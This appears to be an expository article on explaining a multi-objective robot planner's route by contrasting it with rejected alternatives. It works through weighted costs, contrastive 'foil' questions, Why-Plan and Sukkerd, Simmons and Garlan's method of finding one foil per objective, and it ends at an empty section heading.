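# Explaining a robot's plan by comparing it with rejected alternatives on each objective

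## Plans, objectives, weights and rejected alternatives

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before a machine carries it out. A program called a planner starts from a model of the task, which describes the possible states of the world, the actions available to the machine, and the effect and cost of each action. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, usually the sequence with the lowest total cost. Researchers have used planners to send underwater vehicles around inspection points and to keep an electricity network within its limits at peak demand.

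People who share a building or a job with a robot sometimes ask why it chose a particular plan. If its planner weighs several objectives against each other, the robot can give a tradeoff explanation, which compares the chosen plan with a rejected alternative. For example, it might say that another route would have been five minutes faster but had a higher risk of hitting something. This also gives listeners information about the robot's priorities, because someone had to decide how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a collision. How much listeners could infer about those priorities and whether they actually do so are separate questions.

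If every action has exactly the effect that the model predicts, a plan can be a list of actions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a plan this way, and defines a policy as a mapping from every state to the action to take there. Robots often need policies. For example, a robot that drives fast down a cluttered corridor may bump into a box, and it needs an action ready whether or not it does.

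The usual model for planning under this kind of uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a number for each step that measures how good or bad the step is. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write that number as a reward to maximise; a cost to minimise is the same thing with the sign reversed. With several objectives, each step has several numbers, one per objective. The expected amount of objective $i$ that a policy $\pi$ incurs from state $s$ until the goal is then

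$$J_i^\pi(s) = q_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, J_i^\pi(s'),$$

where $q_i$ is what the next action adds and the sum averages what remains over the states that may follow. Two cluttered stretches of corridor, each with one chance in ten of a bump, give 0.2 expected collisions.

### Four routes through an office

A robot has to deliver a package in an office building. It should arrive soon, avoid obstacles, and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. The setting comes from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020). The four routes below are invented, with weights of 1 per minute, 30 per expected collision and 0.5 per point of intrusiveness.

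| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Intrusiveness points | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 17.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 24.5 |
| C | 12 | 0.2 | 1 | 18.5 |
| D | 16 | 0.1 | 3 | 20.5 |

Route A's total is 1 × 10 + 30 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 17.5, the lowest of the four, so the robot takes A. In general, the cost of a step is $C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, q_i(s,a)$, with a positive weight $k_i$ for each objective. Because expected values add up, the planner can apply the weights at every step and get the same total as if it had weighted the whole route at the end. It can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary one with a single cost. Roijers and colleagues point out that non-linear ways of combining objectives lose this property, so the standard methods may no longer apply. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) write in *SURF* that reducing several objectives to one number is popular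 because it is simple and scalable.

Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all three would double every total and leave A in front. A person would therefore want to know the exchange rates between objectives. This robot accepts up to 30 minutes of delay to avoid one expected collision, and up to half a minute to avoid one point of intrusiveness. The second rate is harder to interpret because a modeller has to make up the points, for instance by assigning more of them to private offices than to public hallways, whereas minutes and collisions exist outside the planner. Sukkerd and colleagues concede that a sum of such points has no well-defined meaning.

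All four routes are Pareto-optimal, which means that no route is at least as good as another on every objective and better on one. B is the fastest, C the least intrusive and D the safest, while A is faster than C and D and safer than B. A fifth route with 13 minutes, 0.3 collisions and 3 points would not be Pareto-optimal, because A is faster, safer and no more intrusive. No positive weights could make the robot choose that fifth route, but the weights do determine which of the original four it chooses. If the weight on collisions falls from 30 to 5, B has the smallest total. If it rises to 100, D does. If it stays at 30 but the weight on intrusiveness rises to 2, C does.

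A plan can be Pareto-optimal without having the lowest weighted total under any choice of weights. Suppose that only minutes and intrusiveness count and that there are three routes, with values (4, 14), (14, 4) and (10, 10). The middle route is Pareto-optimal, but the two outer routes average (9, 9), so at least one of them has a lower total than the middle route whatever the weights. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes each Pareto-optimal solution as the best one under some function that combines the objectives into a single number, but that function need not be a weighted sum. Jiang and colleagues also note that evenly spaced weights usually give an uneven spread of plans along the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal solutions.

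Roijers and colleagues argue against relying in practice on Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which they cite as the most direct statement of the view that one number is enough for any goal. Setting the weights forces people to judge hypothetical trades, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. In their example, a new train line spoils a beautiful view, and people must decide how many minutes of commuting the view is worth. Decision analysts therefore usually show people the alternatives before asking for their preferences. For the same reason, it helps to explain a plan by comparing it with rejected ones. Few people have a considered opinion on whether 30 is the right weight for a collision, but most could say whether they would have wanted the robot to take route B. They have reason to check, because, as Sukkerd and colleagues argue, some mismatch between a robot's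 objective function and its user's preferences is inevitable when preferences shift with time and context.

### Why a question carries a foil

A person who asks why the robot took route A usually has in mind something else it could have done. Philosophers had already noticed this about why-questions in general. Lipton's *Making a Difference* begins with a fire caused by both oxygen and a spark, though normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event also depends on who is asking. A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock food. They can agree on all the facts, because the peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

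In the question "why A rather than B?", B is the foil. A cause that explains why A was chosen over one foil may not explain why it was chosen over another. In the office example, "because it has few collisions" is a good answer to "why A rather than B?" but a bad answer to "why A rather than C?", since C has just as few. The robot chose A over C because A takes two minutes less, and over D because A takes six minutes less, even though D has fewer collisions.

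According to the philosopher David Lewis, an explanation of such a contrast must cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects with a variant of Lewis's own example. An invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, but not if Oxford also invited him, even though the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition. Lipton proposes instead that an explanation cite a difference between the two cases, typically a cause present in one with nothing corresponding to it in the other. He admits that the proposal is incomplete and leaves open, among other questions, what to do when several differences work against each other.

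Any two Pareto-optimal plans with different values pose that problem, because each is better than the other on at least one objective. If the planner minimises a weighted sum, arithmetic can solve the problem, but only for someone who knows the weights. Route B saves five minutes, which takes 5 off its total, but its extra 0.4 collisions add 12. Its total is therefore 24.5, which is 7 more than the other route's 17.5.

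Lipton also argues that people use foils because simply asking "why?" is too vague. If a car belches black smoke, a complete account of the causes would include many that also keep the engine running, and a driver who removed one of those might only break the car. The driver can narrow the search to what went wrong by asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications and brought this work, along with a large body of psychology, to computer scientists. One of his four main findings is that explanations are contrastive. He took the terms "fact" and "foil" from Lipton's earlier *Contrastive Explanation*. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather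 than letting Michael do it. Listeners are good at guessing which is meant from wording and tone, but a machine may not be. Falling back on reading "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?" helps little, because a full answer to that question has to give all the causes of A.

Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every plain why-question has an implicit foil. They argue that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. This dispute matters less for a robot in an office, since a person who stops to question a route probably expected a different one. Miller's conclusion that references to probabilities are less effective explanations than references to causes is a bigger problem, because "0.4 more expected collisions" is a statement about probabilities. It is unclear how far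 his conclusion applies here, because expected collisions are what the planner minimises, not just statistical evidence about it.

Planning researchers took up the contrastive question in the same year. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had launched a programme on explainable AI that dealt mainly with machine learning. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argued in *Explainable Planning* that planners were a promising place to start, because they work from explicit models that people can also read. They listed six questions an explainable planner should be able to answer. Three are about why something cannot be done, why the machine needs to replan, and why it does not. The other three are about choice. They wrote that "Why did you do that?" often means the questioner would have done something else. "Why didn't you do something else?" makes the foil explicit, and "why is your way more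 efficient, safer or cheaper?" also names the measure of comparison.

Reciting the steps of the search algorithm does not answer these questions. Fox and colleagues proposed running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the action the person suggests, letting the planner continue from there, and comparing the costs of the two plans. The planner may undo the suggested action and return to its original plan, so this method takes some care. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) took the same approach and held that a plan is justified if it is no worse than what the user would have chosen. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turned to questions from users. In 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues still counted contrast with counterfactual plans among the more popular ways to explain a plan in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*.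 They also listed multiple objectives among the things that continue to make a solution hard to communicate.

However, judging whether a plan is "no worse" than another requires a measure. Fox and colleagues note that one plan may take longer but cost less than another, and which is better depends on the relative value of time and money, so the machine has to infer which measure the questioner has in mind. Their worked example avoids this problem by comparing only total duration.

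### What the questioner may not know

Fox and colleagues describe a request for explanation as an attempt to obtain knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. With a planner that weighs objectives, the missing knowledge may be a fact about the world, an option, or the weights, and an answer that supplies the wrong one will not satisfy the questioner.

The example in *Explainable Planning* shows how easily this happens. Two rovers have to collect a rock sample, a soil sample and an image, and a user asks why Rover0 took the rock sample and not Rover1. When the planner is barred from using Rover0 for that job, it finds a plan that takes 63 time units instead of the original 53. The answer is therefore that the alternative is worse, which Fox and colleagues themselves call not very satisfactory. The user didn't know that Rover0 cannot reach the soil and that only Rover1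 carries the camera, so collecting the rock sample was the only job Rover0 could do.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) bases its theory of explanation on such gaps in factual knowledge. A person judges the plan by their own model of the task, which may differ from the machine's. An explanation changes the person's model so that the plan is optimal under it. In the office, a user may not know that somebody has filled the short corridor with boxes, and telling them so may be enough to explain the plan.

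A user may also have every fact right but fail to work out what the alternatives are or what they would lead to. They may know the map, the boxes and the private offices, but have never thought of route C or not realize that route B would result in 0.6 expected collisions. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues treat people's limited ability to draw inferences as a source of questions distinct from a faulty model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) recommends letting people raise the specific alternatives they expected as one remedy for this limitation.

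Finally, a user could see the whole table of minutes, collisions and points and still not know why the robot took A, because they do not know that it counts a collision as 30 minutes. In the 2020 survey, costs are part of the planning model, so a wrong idea of the weights is one more difference between models. It deserves separate treatment because its remedy is different. A user who learns about the boxes will normally accept the correction, but one who learns about the 30-minute weight may rightly object that the robot has its priorities wrong. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) names ignorance of how the planner works internally as one reason why people ask a robot to justify itself. For someone deciding whether to trust the route, the weights are the part of those workings that matters.

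Tradeoff explanations address the missing options and the missing weights. The robot names route B and gives its values, so the user sees an alternative with its consequences already worked out. The robot also says it rejected B, which is evidence about the weights, but only enough to bound the exchange rate between minutes and collisions. The explanation doesn't show the facts behind the figures. If somebody cleared the boxes away last night and the robot's map still shows them, the robot will still report 0.6 expected collisions for route B, and the user can't detect the error from the comparison alone.

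## Why-Plan: comparing the robot's route with the route a person expects

Someone who asks a robot "Why does your plan go this way?" has another route in mind but hasn't said which. In *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (2018), Korpan and Epstein proposed that the robot guess that route. Their method, Why-Plan, assumes that the person has one objective and the robot has another. It finds the best route for each objective and describes the difference between the two routes in a sentence. In their example, a robot takes a longer route because the shorter one runs through a crowd. It tells the person, "Although there may be a somewhat shorter way ..."

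Why-Plan works with SemaFORR, a program that steers a robot through buildings. SemaFORR plans a route in advance and then chooses each move along it. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) had already explained the individual moves. SemaFORR chooses many of them by having small procedures score the options, and WHY puts the strongest scores for and against into words. The robot might say that it moved forward to get close to the target, although it didn't want to go somewhere it had been before. These reasons don't explain why the whole route runs where it does.

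### Scoring each route on both objectives

The robot plans on a graph whose nodes are locations and whose edges are direct moves between them. Each edge has a weight, and the standard search algorithm A* finds the route with the lowest total weight. Planning for a different objective only requires changing the weights. Korpan and Epstein use an objective $H$ for the person, which in their example is the length of the route. They use an objective $R$ for the robot, whose weights combine distance with the crowding the robot has observed.

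Why-Plan runs A* once with each set of costs, from the robot's current position to its goal. One search gives the route that the person supposedly has in mind, $P_H$, and the other gives the robot's own route, $P_R$. Why-Plan then scores both routes on both objectives and takes two differences:

$$D_H = H(P_R) - H(P_H) \ge 0, \qquad D_R = R(P_R) - R(P_H) \le 0.$$

$D_H$ is the extra length of the robot's route. It can't be negative, because $P_H$ is the shortest route on the map. $D_R$ can't be positive, because $P_R$ has the lowest cost under $R$ of any route. Both facts require the two searches to use the same map, start and goal. In the office example, a person who cared only about minutes would expect route B, which makes $D_H$ 5 and $D_R$ −7.

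The robot chooses its sentence based on the signs of the differences. If both are zero, it says that its way is just as short and equally crowded. If only $D_H$ is zero, there is no extra length to acknowledge, so it says only that its way is less crowded. If neither is zero, it uses the "although" sentence, which acknowledges the extra length before saying that its way is less crowded. A fourth case, a longer route that is no better for the robot, is possible in principle, but Korpan and Epstein leave it out because it does not occur with their crowd-avoiding planner.

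The designers also choose numerical bands that turn each difference into a phrase:

| | "a bit" | "somewhat" | "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length ($D_H$) | up to 1 | above 1, up to 10 | above 10 |
| Saving under the robot's objective ($-D_R$) | below 500 | 500 to just under 1,500 | 1,500 or more |

For the robot avoiding the crowd, $D_H$ is 9.6 and $D_R$ is −6,729, which give the phrases "somewhat shorter" and "a lot less crowded". Because $R$ includes distance, 6,729 is the net reduction in $R$ after counting the extra distance of the robot's route, not a measure of crowding alone. If $R$ is a weighted sum, "less crowded" is still true, since a longer route can only have a lower total if it encounters less crowding.

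Korpan and Epstein tested Why-Plan in a simulated office measuring 60 by 90 metres, where a robot travelled to 40 destinations. Why-Plan produced 3,327 explanations in an average of 4.9 milliseconds each, fast enough for a real robot to answer at any point on its way. It gave about 83 explanations per trip, so many of them must concern nearly the same choice of route from slightly different positions. The researchers read the explanations themselves and judged them intelligible, but had not yet tested them with other people, as they planned to do.

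### Where the assumptions can fail

Why-Plan cannot check its guess about the foil. A person who expected the robot to pass the reception desk, or to avoid the crowd by an even wider margin, will still hear about the shortest route. Sometimes the differences suggest that the guess is wrong. If both differences are zero, the robot's route is already as short as any, so a person who expected the shortest route would have had little reason to ask, unless two routes tie for shortest. The robot still replies that its route is just as short, which probably doesn't answer the person's question.

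Another problem is that both searches start from the robot's current position. Suppose the direct corridor is 40 metres long and the detour is 50, and a person asks for an explanation after the robot has covered 30 metres of the detour. The shortest way to the goal is now to carry on, so both differences are zero and the robot answers that its route is as short as any. But the person wanted to know why it took the detour. Fox and colleagues' proposal avoids this by planning again from the point of the disputed action.

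Why-Plan also assumes that the person and the robot know the same things about distances and crowds. If the person doesn't know that a door is locked, the shortest route on the robot's map is not the one they are thinking of. Korpan and Epstein acknowledge that a question may come from such a gap in knowledge, which Chakraborti and colleagues address by correcting the person's model. The assumption is a little odd for crowding, since a person who knew about the crowd could often guess why the robot avoided it. The phrase "a lot less crowded" may help most when the assumption is false, because it tells the person about a crowd they hadn't noticed.

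Replacing amounts with adjectives does more to limit what a listener can learn about the weights. The robot describes an extra 1.5 metres and an extra 9.6 metres both as "somewhat", whether the whole trip is 12 metres or 100. The top band for crowding has no upper limit. Suppose that $R$ is distance plus a weight times crowding. The detour then adds 9.6 to the robot's total, and the lighter crowding subtracts 6,738.6. If the weight on crowding were a quarter as large, the route would still save about 1,675, and if it were a hundred times as large, the saving would be far larger. As long as the robot took the same route, it would give the same explanation in all three cases.

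Printing the two numbers would not be enough, because 6,729 is in the planner's own cost units. To learn anything about how the robot trades distance against crowding, a listener would need the crowding in units they understand, such as the number of people the robot would have to pass. They could then at least conclude that the robot will go 9.6 metres out of its way to avoid that many people.

Korpan and Epstein suggest applying Why-Plan to a route from a person or an unfamiliar planner to infer how that person or planner weighted the objectives, though they did not build this. Their example is "You appear to consider distance twice as important as travel time." It would have been just as useful for the robot to describe its own weights this way.

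### Planning with several objectives

Epstein and Korpan (2019), in *Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model*, gave SemaFORR three planners with different preferences. As the robot travels, it learns which areas are open, where the hallways are, and which patches of floor it has often crossed. Each planner favours one of these by adjusting the distances on the map. For instance, the planner that favours open areas divides the length of an edge by four if both ends lie in such areas, and multiplies it by ten if neither does. It would therefore choose a route of up to 40 metres through open areas to avoid one metre outside them.

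Each planner then scores all three proposed routes by its own objective. SemaFORR rescales the scores to run from 0 to 10 and chooses the route with the lowest total. The rescaling appears to depend on the routes being compared. If it does, the robot has no fixed rate for trading one objective against another, so a ten-unit difference in one planner's original scores might matter a lot on one trip and hardly at all on another.

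The explanation leaves out the vote. It compares the winning route with the shortest one only on length and on the objective of the planner that proposed the winner, then fits the two differences into the 2018 templates. The inequalities still hold, because each planner's route is the best by that planner's costs. But in an example Epstein and Korpan use to illustrate the vote, the planner for open areas wins partly because its route is also fairly short and passes through a hallway. An explanation that mentioned only open areas would state a real advantage of the route but omit some of the reasons SemaFORR chose it.

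This version answers more questions. Asked "What's another way we could go?", the robot offers the shortest route and says that it is somewhat shorter but a lot farther from known hallways. This is a tradeoff explanation in which the robot supplies the alternative itself. Asked what makes its plan better than the person's, the robot mentions only its own plan's advantage. It doesn't find out what the person's plan is, and again uses the shortest route for comparison. When someone asks how sure it is, the robot looks up the sizes of the two differences in a grid of nine combinations, each of which the designers have labeled "really", "only somewhat" or "not" sure. For example, it might be "really sure" because its route is a lot better at following hallways and only somewhat longer. This comes close to stating a priority, since the grid records which tradeoffs the designers consider clearly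 worthwhile, but the designers' priority may not match the planner's costs.

Epstein and Korpan again tested the explanations in simulation, this time with only the hallway planner supplying the robot's route. The robot visited 80 targets on one floor of a large Manhattan building and answered every question at every decision point in under 7 milliseconds on average. A readability formula rated the answers at about an American sixth-grade level. Such formulas count letters, words and sentences, so they don't measure whether a reader understood why the robot went that way. *Plan Explanations that Exploit a Cognitive Spatial Model* (Korpan and Epstein, 2021) also uses several competing plans, each with its own measure, to express the robot's intentions and confidence.

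### An experiment with guessed foils

A system can avoid guessing the foil by letting the user name it, or by finding foils through optimisation, as Sukkerd and colleagues do. Guessing spares the user from having to name a foil, but it helps only if the guessed foil is good enough. The best evidence on this comes from decision support, where a program recommends an option and a person decides. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters.

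Their method resembles Why-Plan, but its guess about what a person expects is learned from data. One formula scores each exercise by how well it suits the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers fitted its weights twice, once to a kinesiology expert's choices and once to those of ordinary people recruited online. The expert's weights normally determine the recommendation, and the ordinary people's weights determine the foil, which is their highest-scoring exercise other than the expert's choice. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants both muscle and flexibility, the program recommends pilates and adds that many people would choose resistance training. Its explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

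The analysis covered 628 participants in five groups. Each participant solved five problems alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more alone. The table gives average scores, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Support during the 14 problems | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the guessed foil | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 57% | 43% |
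| Contrast with a random foil | 54% | 41% |
| Reasons for the recommendation only | 58% | 39% |
| None | 31% | 32% |

People who saw the guessed foil later did significantly better on their own than people who saw only reasons for the recommendation. The evidence that the quality of the guess matters is weaker, because the difference between guessed and random foils was not significant (p = 0.09). This may be because, as Buçinca and colleagues point out, even a random exercise suited the character in some respects. A random route through an office could be absurd, so a bad guess might do more harm when a robot explains its route.

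The guess also did no worse than the participant's actual answer, which should have been the perfect foil. But the two conditions are not fully comparable, because participants whose answer matched the recommendation saw only reasons in its favour and no contrast. Participants who had to answer first also felt less competent and less free in their choices. This may not apply to a robot's user, who asks about a route the robot has already chosen and isn't having their own decision corrected. People's choices of exercise varied a lot, and Buçinca and colleagues expect that a model fitted to each person would produce better foils than their model of the average person. Why-Plan's assumption that everybody wants the shortest route is cruder than either model.

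Guessed foils did not protect people from bad advice. In about three cases out of ten, the researchers made the program recommend a wrong answer. It recommended the answer ordinary people were most likely to choose and contrasted it with their next most likely wrong answer. Participants who saw this foil followed the wrong recommendation 58% of the time, the same rate as those who saw no foil. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who compared two poor options settled for the better one. A robot that picks its own foils could likewise make a poor route look well chosen by comparing it with a worse one.

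It is also unclear what the participants learned. They could have improved by learning a fact, such as that pilates builds flexibility, or by noticing that the expert gave flexibility more weight than they did. The test measured agreement with the expert, so it could not separate the two. This hardly matters for exercise advice, where the aim was to choose as the expert would, but it matters more for a robot, because a user may know the robot's priorities and still reject them.

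## Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan: one rejected alternative for each objective

In the method that Sukkerd and colleagues published in 2020, the robot takes each objective in turn and looks for a plan that would have done better on it than the plan it chose, while giving up as little as possible on the others. It then tells the user what each of these alternatives would have gained and lost, and that the gain was not worth the loss. A robot with three objectives offers at most three alternatives, and it doesn't need to guess which plan the user expected.

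Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan presented an earlier version of the method in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018). It consisted of a way to write down a planning problem so that a program can explain the solution, and an algorithm that justifies a plan by contrasting it with alternatives. They demonstrated it on a mobile robot. The 2020 paper added a full account of how to compute the foils and an experiment testing whether the explanations help people judge a plan.

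### A model that keeps the objectives apart

If the model stores only the weighted cost of each step, nobody can tell afterwards that 6 of route A's 17.5 came from collisions. Garlan and Schmerl (2019), in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, consider it infeasible to recover this kind of information by inspecting the policy by hand. The policy doesn't include the concepts that users care about or show which objectives conflict.

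Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask the designer to write the problem in a richer form. Variables describe the state of the world, such as the robot's location and speed setting. Each variable and action has a type, and each type has attributes that a person could name. A location has an area, which is public, semi-private or private. A move between locations has a distance and an obstacle density, which is none, sparse or dense.

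Each objective has its own function, which uses these attributes to calculate how much a single action is expected to add to that objective's total. Distance affects travel time, obstacle density affects collisions, and the type of area affects intrusiveness. The designer also supplies a vocabulary that links each objective to the words the robot should use. Because the functions are separate, the system can calculate the minutes, collisions and intrusiveness of any plan, whether or not the planner chose it.

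The attributes also let the system show where its figures come from, by drawing each plan on a map with the features that determine the plan's values. A user may then notice that the map is out of date, which they could not tell from the figures alone.

In their example, the robot can drive at full or half speed, and it risks a collision when it passes obstacles at full speed. A rejected alternative may therefore follow the same corridors as the chosen plan at a different speed, so the picture has to show speed as well as the route.

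### Counts, measurements and made-up scales

Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective, because a robot should report each kind differently:

| Kind of objective | Example | What the robot reports |
|---|---|---|
| Counted events | Collisions | The expected number of events |
| Standard measurements | Travel time | An amount in ordinary units, such as 10 minutes |
| Non-standard measurements | Intrusiveness | How often each degree of it occurs |

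Non-standard measurements cover properties that have no accepted unit, or whose unit the modeller cannot measure. For intrusiveness, for example, the designer defines several degrees and assigns a penalty to each. The sum of these penalties has no clear meaning, so the robot instead reports that it expects to be, say, non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

Suppose the designer of the office robot assigns 1 point to a semi-private room and 3 points to a private office. A total of 3 points could mean passing through three semi-private rooms or one private office. The planner treats these as equal, but the people in the building may not, and a count of each type of room shows them which kind of route the robot would take.

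However, the counts don't show the penalties, so a user who hears that one route is very intrusive at one location and another is somewhat intrusive at three can't tell that the planner penalises them equally. Setting those penalties is a judgement about priorities, just as setting the weights is. Below, routes A, B and D each pass through three semi-private rooms and route C passes through one.

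### Searching for a better plan on one objective

To find a foil for objective $i$, the system starts from the chosen plan's value on it, $D_i$, and subtracts an improvement $\delta_i$. The result, $\theta_i = D_i - \delta_i$, is a cap. The system then solves the planning problem again, this time accepting only plans whose expected value on objective $i$ is no higher than the cap. It also changes the cost of each step to

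$$C^{(i)}(s,a) = k_i'\,C_i(s,a) + \sum_{j \neq i} k_j\,C_j(s,a),$$

where $C_j$ is objective $j$ after any rescaling and $k_i'$ is a small weight that replaces the original $k_i$. The other objectives keep their weights. Since the cap already guarantees an improvement on objective $i$, the search can concentrate on losing as little as possible elsewhere. The small weight is still useful for breaking ties. If it were zero, the search might return a slower route when an otherwise identical one was faster.

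In the office, only route B takes less than 10 minutes, only D has fewer than 0.2 expected collisions, and only C has fewer than 3 points. These three routes are therefore the foils for route A. In a larger building, many plans might meet each cap, and the system would choose the one with the lowest total under the changed costs.

A foil found this way is always Pareto-optimal. If another plan were at least as good on every objective and better on one, it would also meet the cap and have a lower total, so the search would have returned it instead. A Pareto-optimal foil can still be one that few users would want.

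### The search as a mixed-integer program

The system does the search by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Its main unknowns are the occupation measures $x_{sa}$, the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the robot drives down a corridor once and has a one-in-ten chance of bumping into a box, $x$ is 1 for driving down the corridor and 0.1 for whatever the robot does after a bump. If it pushes a door until it opens, and each push has a one-in-two chance of working, $x$ for pushing is 2. To get the expected total of any cost, the program multiplies the cost of each action in each state by $x_{sa}$ and adds up the results.

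The values of $x$ have to describe a journey that the robot could actually make. Let $\mathrm{out}(s) = \sum_a x_{sa}$ be the expected number of times the robot acts in state $s$, and let $\mathrm{in}(s) = \sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}P(s \mid s',a)$ be the expected number of times it enters that state. With $s_0$ for the starting state and $G$ for the set of goal states, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
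\min_{x,\Delta}\quad & \sum_s \sum_a x_{sa}\, C^{(i)}(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathrm{out}(s) - \mathrm{in}(s) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s \notin G \cup \{s_0\} \\
& \mathrm{out}(s_0) - \mathrm{in}(s_0) = 1 \\
& \textstyle\sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{in}(g) = 1 \\
& x_{sa} \ge 0, \quad x_{sa}/X \le \Delta_{sa}, \quad \Delta_{sa} \in \{0,1\} \\
& \textstyle\sum_a \Delta_{sa} \le 1 \quad \text{for all } s \\
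& \textstyle\sum_s \sum_a x_{sa}\, q_i(s,a) \le \theta_i .
\end{aligned}
$$

The constraints on $\mathrm{in}$ and $\mathrm{out}$ treat the robot as one unit of flow. They require it to leave the start once more than it enters, reach a goal once, and leave every other state as often as it enters.

Each $\Delta_{sa}$ is a switch, either off (0) or on (1). $X$ is a constant at least as large as any value $x_{sa}$ can take. When a switch is off, $x_{sa}$ must be zero, so the robot never takes that action in that state. When it is on, the constraint has no effect. Only one switch per state can be on, so the robot has a single action for each state it may reach. The system gets the policy from the solution by finding the action with a positive $x_{sa}$ in each state. The last line of the program caps objective $i$.

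Some jobs, such as patrolling a building, have no goal state. For these, Sukkerd and colleagues give a second program that minimises the average cost per step. It has the same kinds of switches and the same cap, plus another set of variables for states that the robot passes through only before settling into its routine.

### Why the robot may not toss a coin

Without the switches, the first program would be an ordinary linear program, which is generally much easier to solve. Solving a linear program is the standard way to plan with a cap, but it can return a randomised policy, in which the robot chooses some actions at random. Suppose the cap on travel time in the office is 9 minutes. The best randomised policy is to take route A four times out of five and route B otherwise. On average, this takes exactly 9 minutes and causes 0.28 collisions.

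Sukkerd and colleagues exclude randomized policies because the robot carries out its decisions only once in a task of this kind, and because a policy without randomness is simpler to describe. The office example supports both reasons. No single delivery would take 9 minutes, and a user who wants to know why the robot didn't take another route would learn little from hearing that it could have chosen its route at random.

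Excluding randomised policies also changes which plans count as Pareto-optimal. An earlier example had three routes with (minutes, intrusiveness) values of (4, 14), (14, 4) and (10, 10). Suppose the robot chooses the 14-minute route and then caps travel time at 13 minutes to find a foil. The search returns the 10-minute route because it is less intrusive than the 4-minute route. If randomised policies were allowed, tossing a coin between the 4-minute and 14-minute routes would average (9, 9) and beat the 10-minute route on both objectives. Because they are excluded, the robot can mention the 10-minute route as a sensible compromise, even though no weights would make it choose that route.

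The drawback is that the integer program may take much longer to solve, and the robot has to solve one for each objective. Korpan and Epstein's robot needed about 5 milliseconds per explanation. Sukkerd and colleagues don't give running times, so it is unclear how large a problem their method could handle while a user waits.

### How much better the foil should be

The simplest choice is to make $\delta_i$ very small, so that the search accepts any improvement. But it might then return a route that is two seconds faster and otherwise almost the same. Garlan (2021) warns in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, a set of slides on the project, that foils with values too close to the chosen plan's don't show tradeoffs well.

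A small $\delta_i$ can also make the robot's choice look better than it is. Suppose the office has another route, E, with 9 minutes, 0.5 expected collisions and 3 points. If the cap on travel time is just under 10 minutes, both B and E meet it. The search now gives minutes hardly any weight, so it returns E, which has fewer expected collisions than B. The robot would then explain that it could have saved one minute, but with 0.3 more expected collisions. Almost anyone would reject that trade. Route B offers a much better one, saving five minutes for 0.4 more expected collisions, and its overall score under the robot's own weights is closer to A's. With a cap of 6 minutes, the search would have returned B.

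If $\delta_i$ is too large, however, there may be no foil. No route in the original office takes 4 minutes or less, so a cap of 4 minutes would rule out all of them, and the user would never hear about B. For this reason Sukkerd and colleagues recommend a soft cap, which a plan may exceed at a price. They add a variable $v_i \ge 0$ for the amount by which the plan exceeds the cap, and a penalty $\phi_i(v_i)$ to the total that the program minimises. The cap in the program then becomes

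$$J_i - v_i \le \theta_i, \qquad J_i \le D_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the plan's expected value on objective $i$. Route B exceeds the cap by only one minute, so the search can now return it. The second inequality prevents the search from returning a plan that is worse than the chosen one on the very objective it was supposed to improve.

The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the cap is 6 minutes and each extra minute adds a fixed penalty. Leaving out travel time, which now hardly counts, route A's total is 7.5 and route B's is 19.5. Route A exceeds the cap by four minutes, so unless the penalty is more than about 3 per minute, A still has the lower total and the search returns the route the robot has already chosen. Sukkerd and colleagues intend the foil to be strictly better on objective $i$, but their inequality also allows an equal value.

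They suggest that a penalty that rises more steeply for larger excesses, such as a quadratic one, may work better. The program can approximate its curve with straight segments, so the formulas remain linear. They consider how to choose the penalty and the cap beyond the scope of their paper, but suggest, among other ideas, taking the cap from a user's question. Garlan's slides describe work on an interactive version.

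### A route that none of the foils reveals

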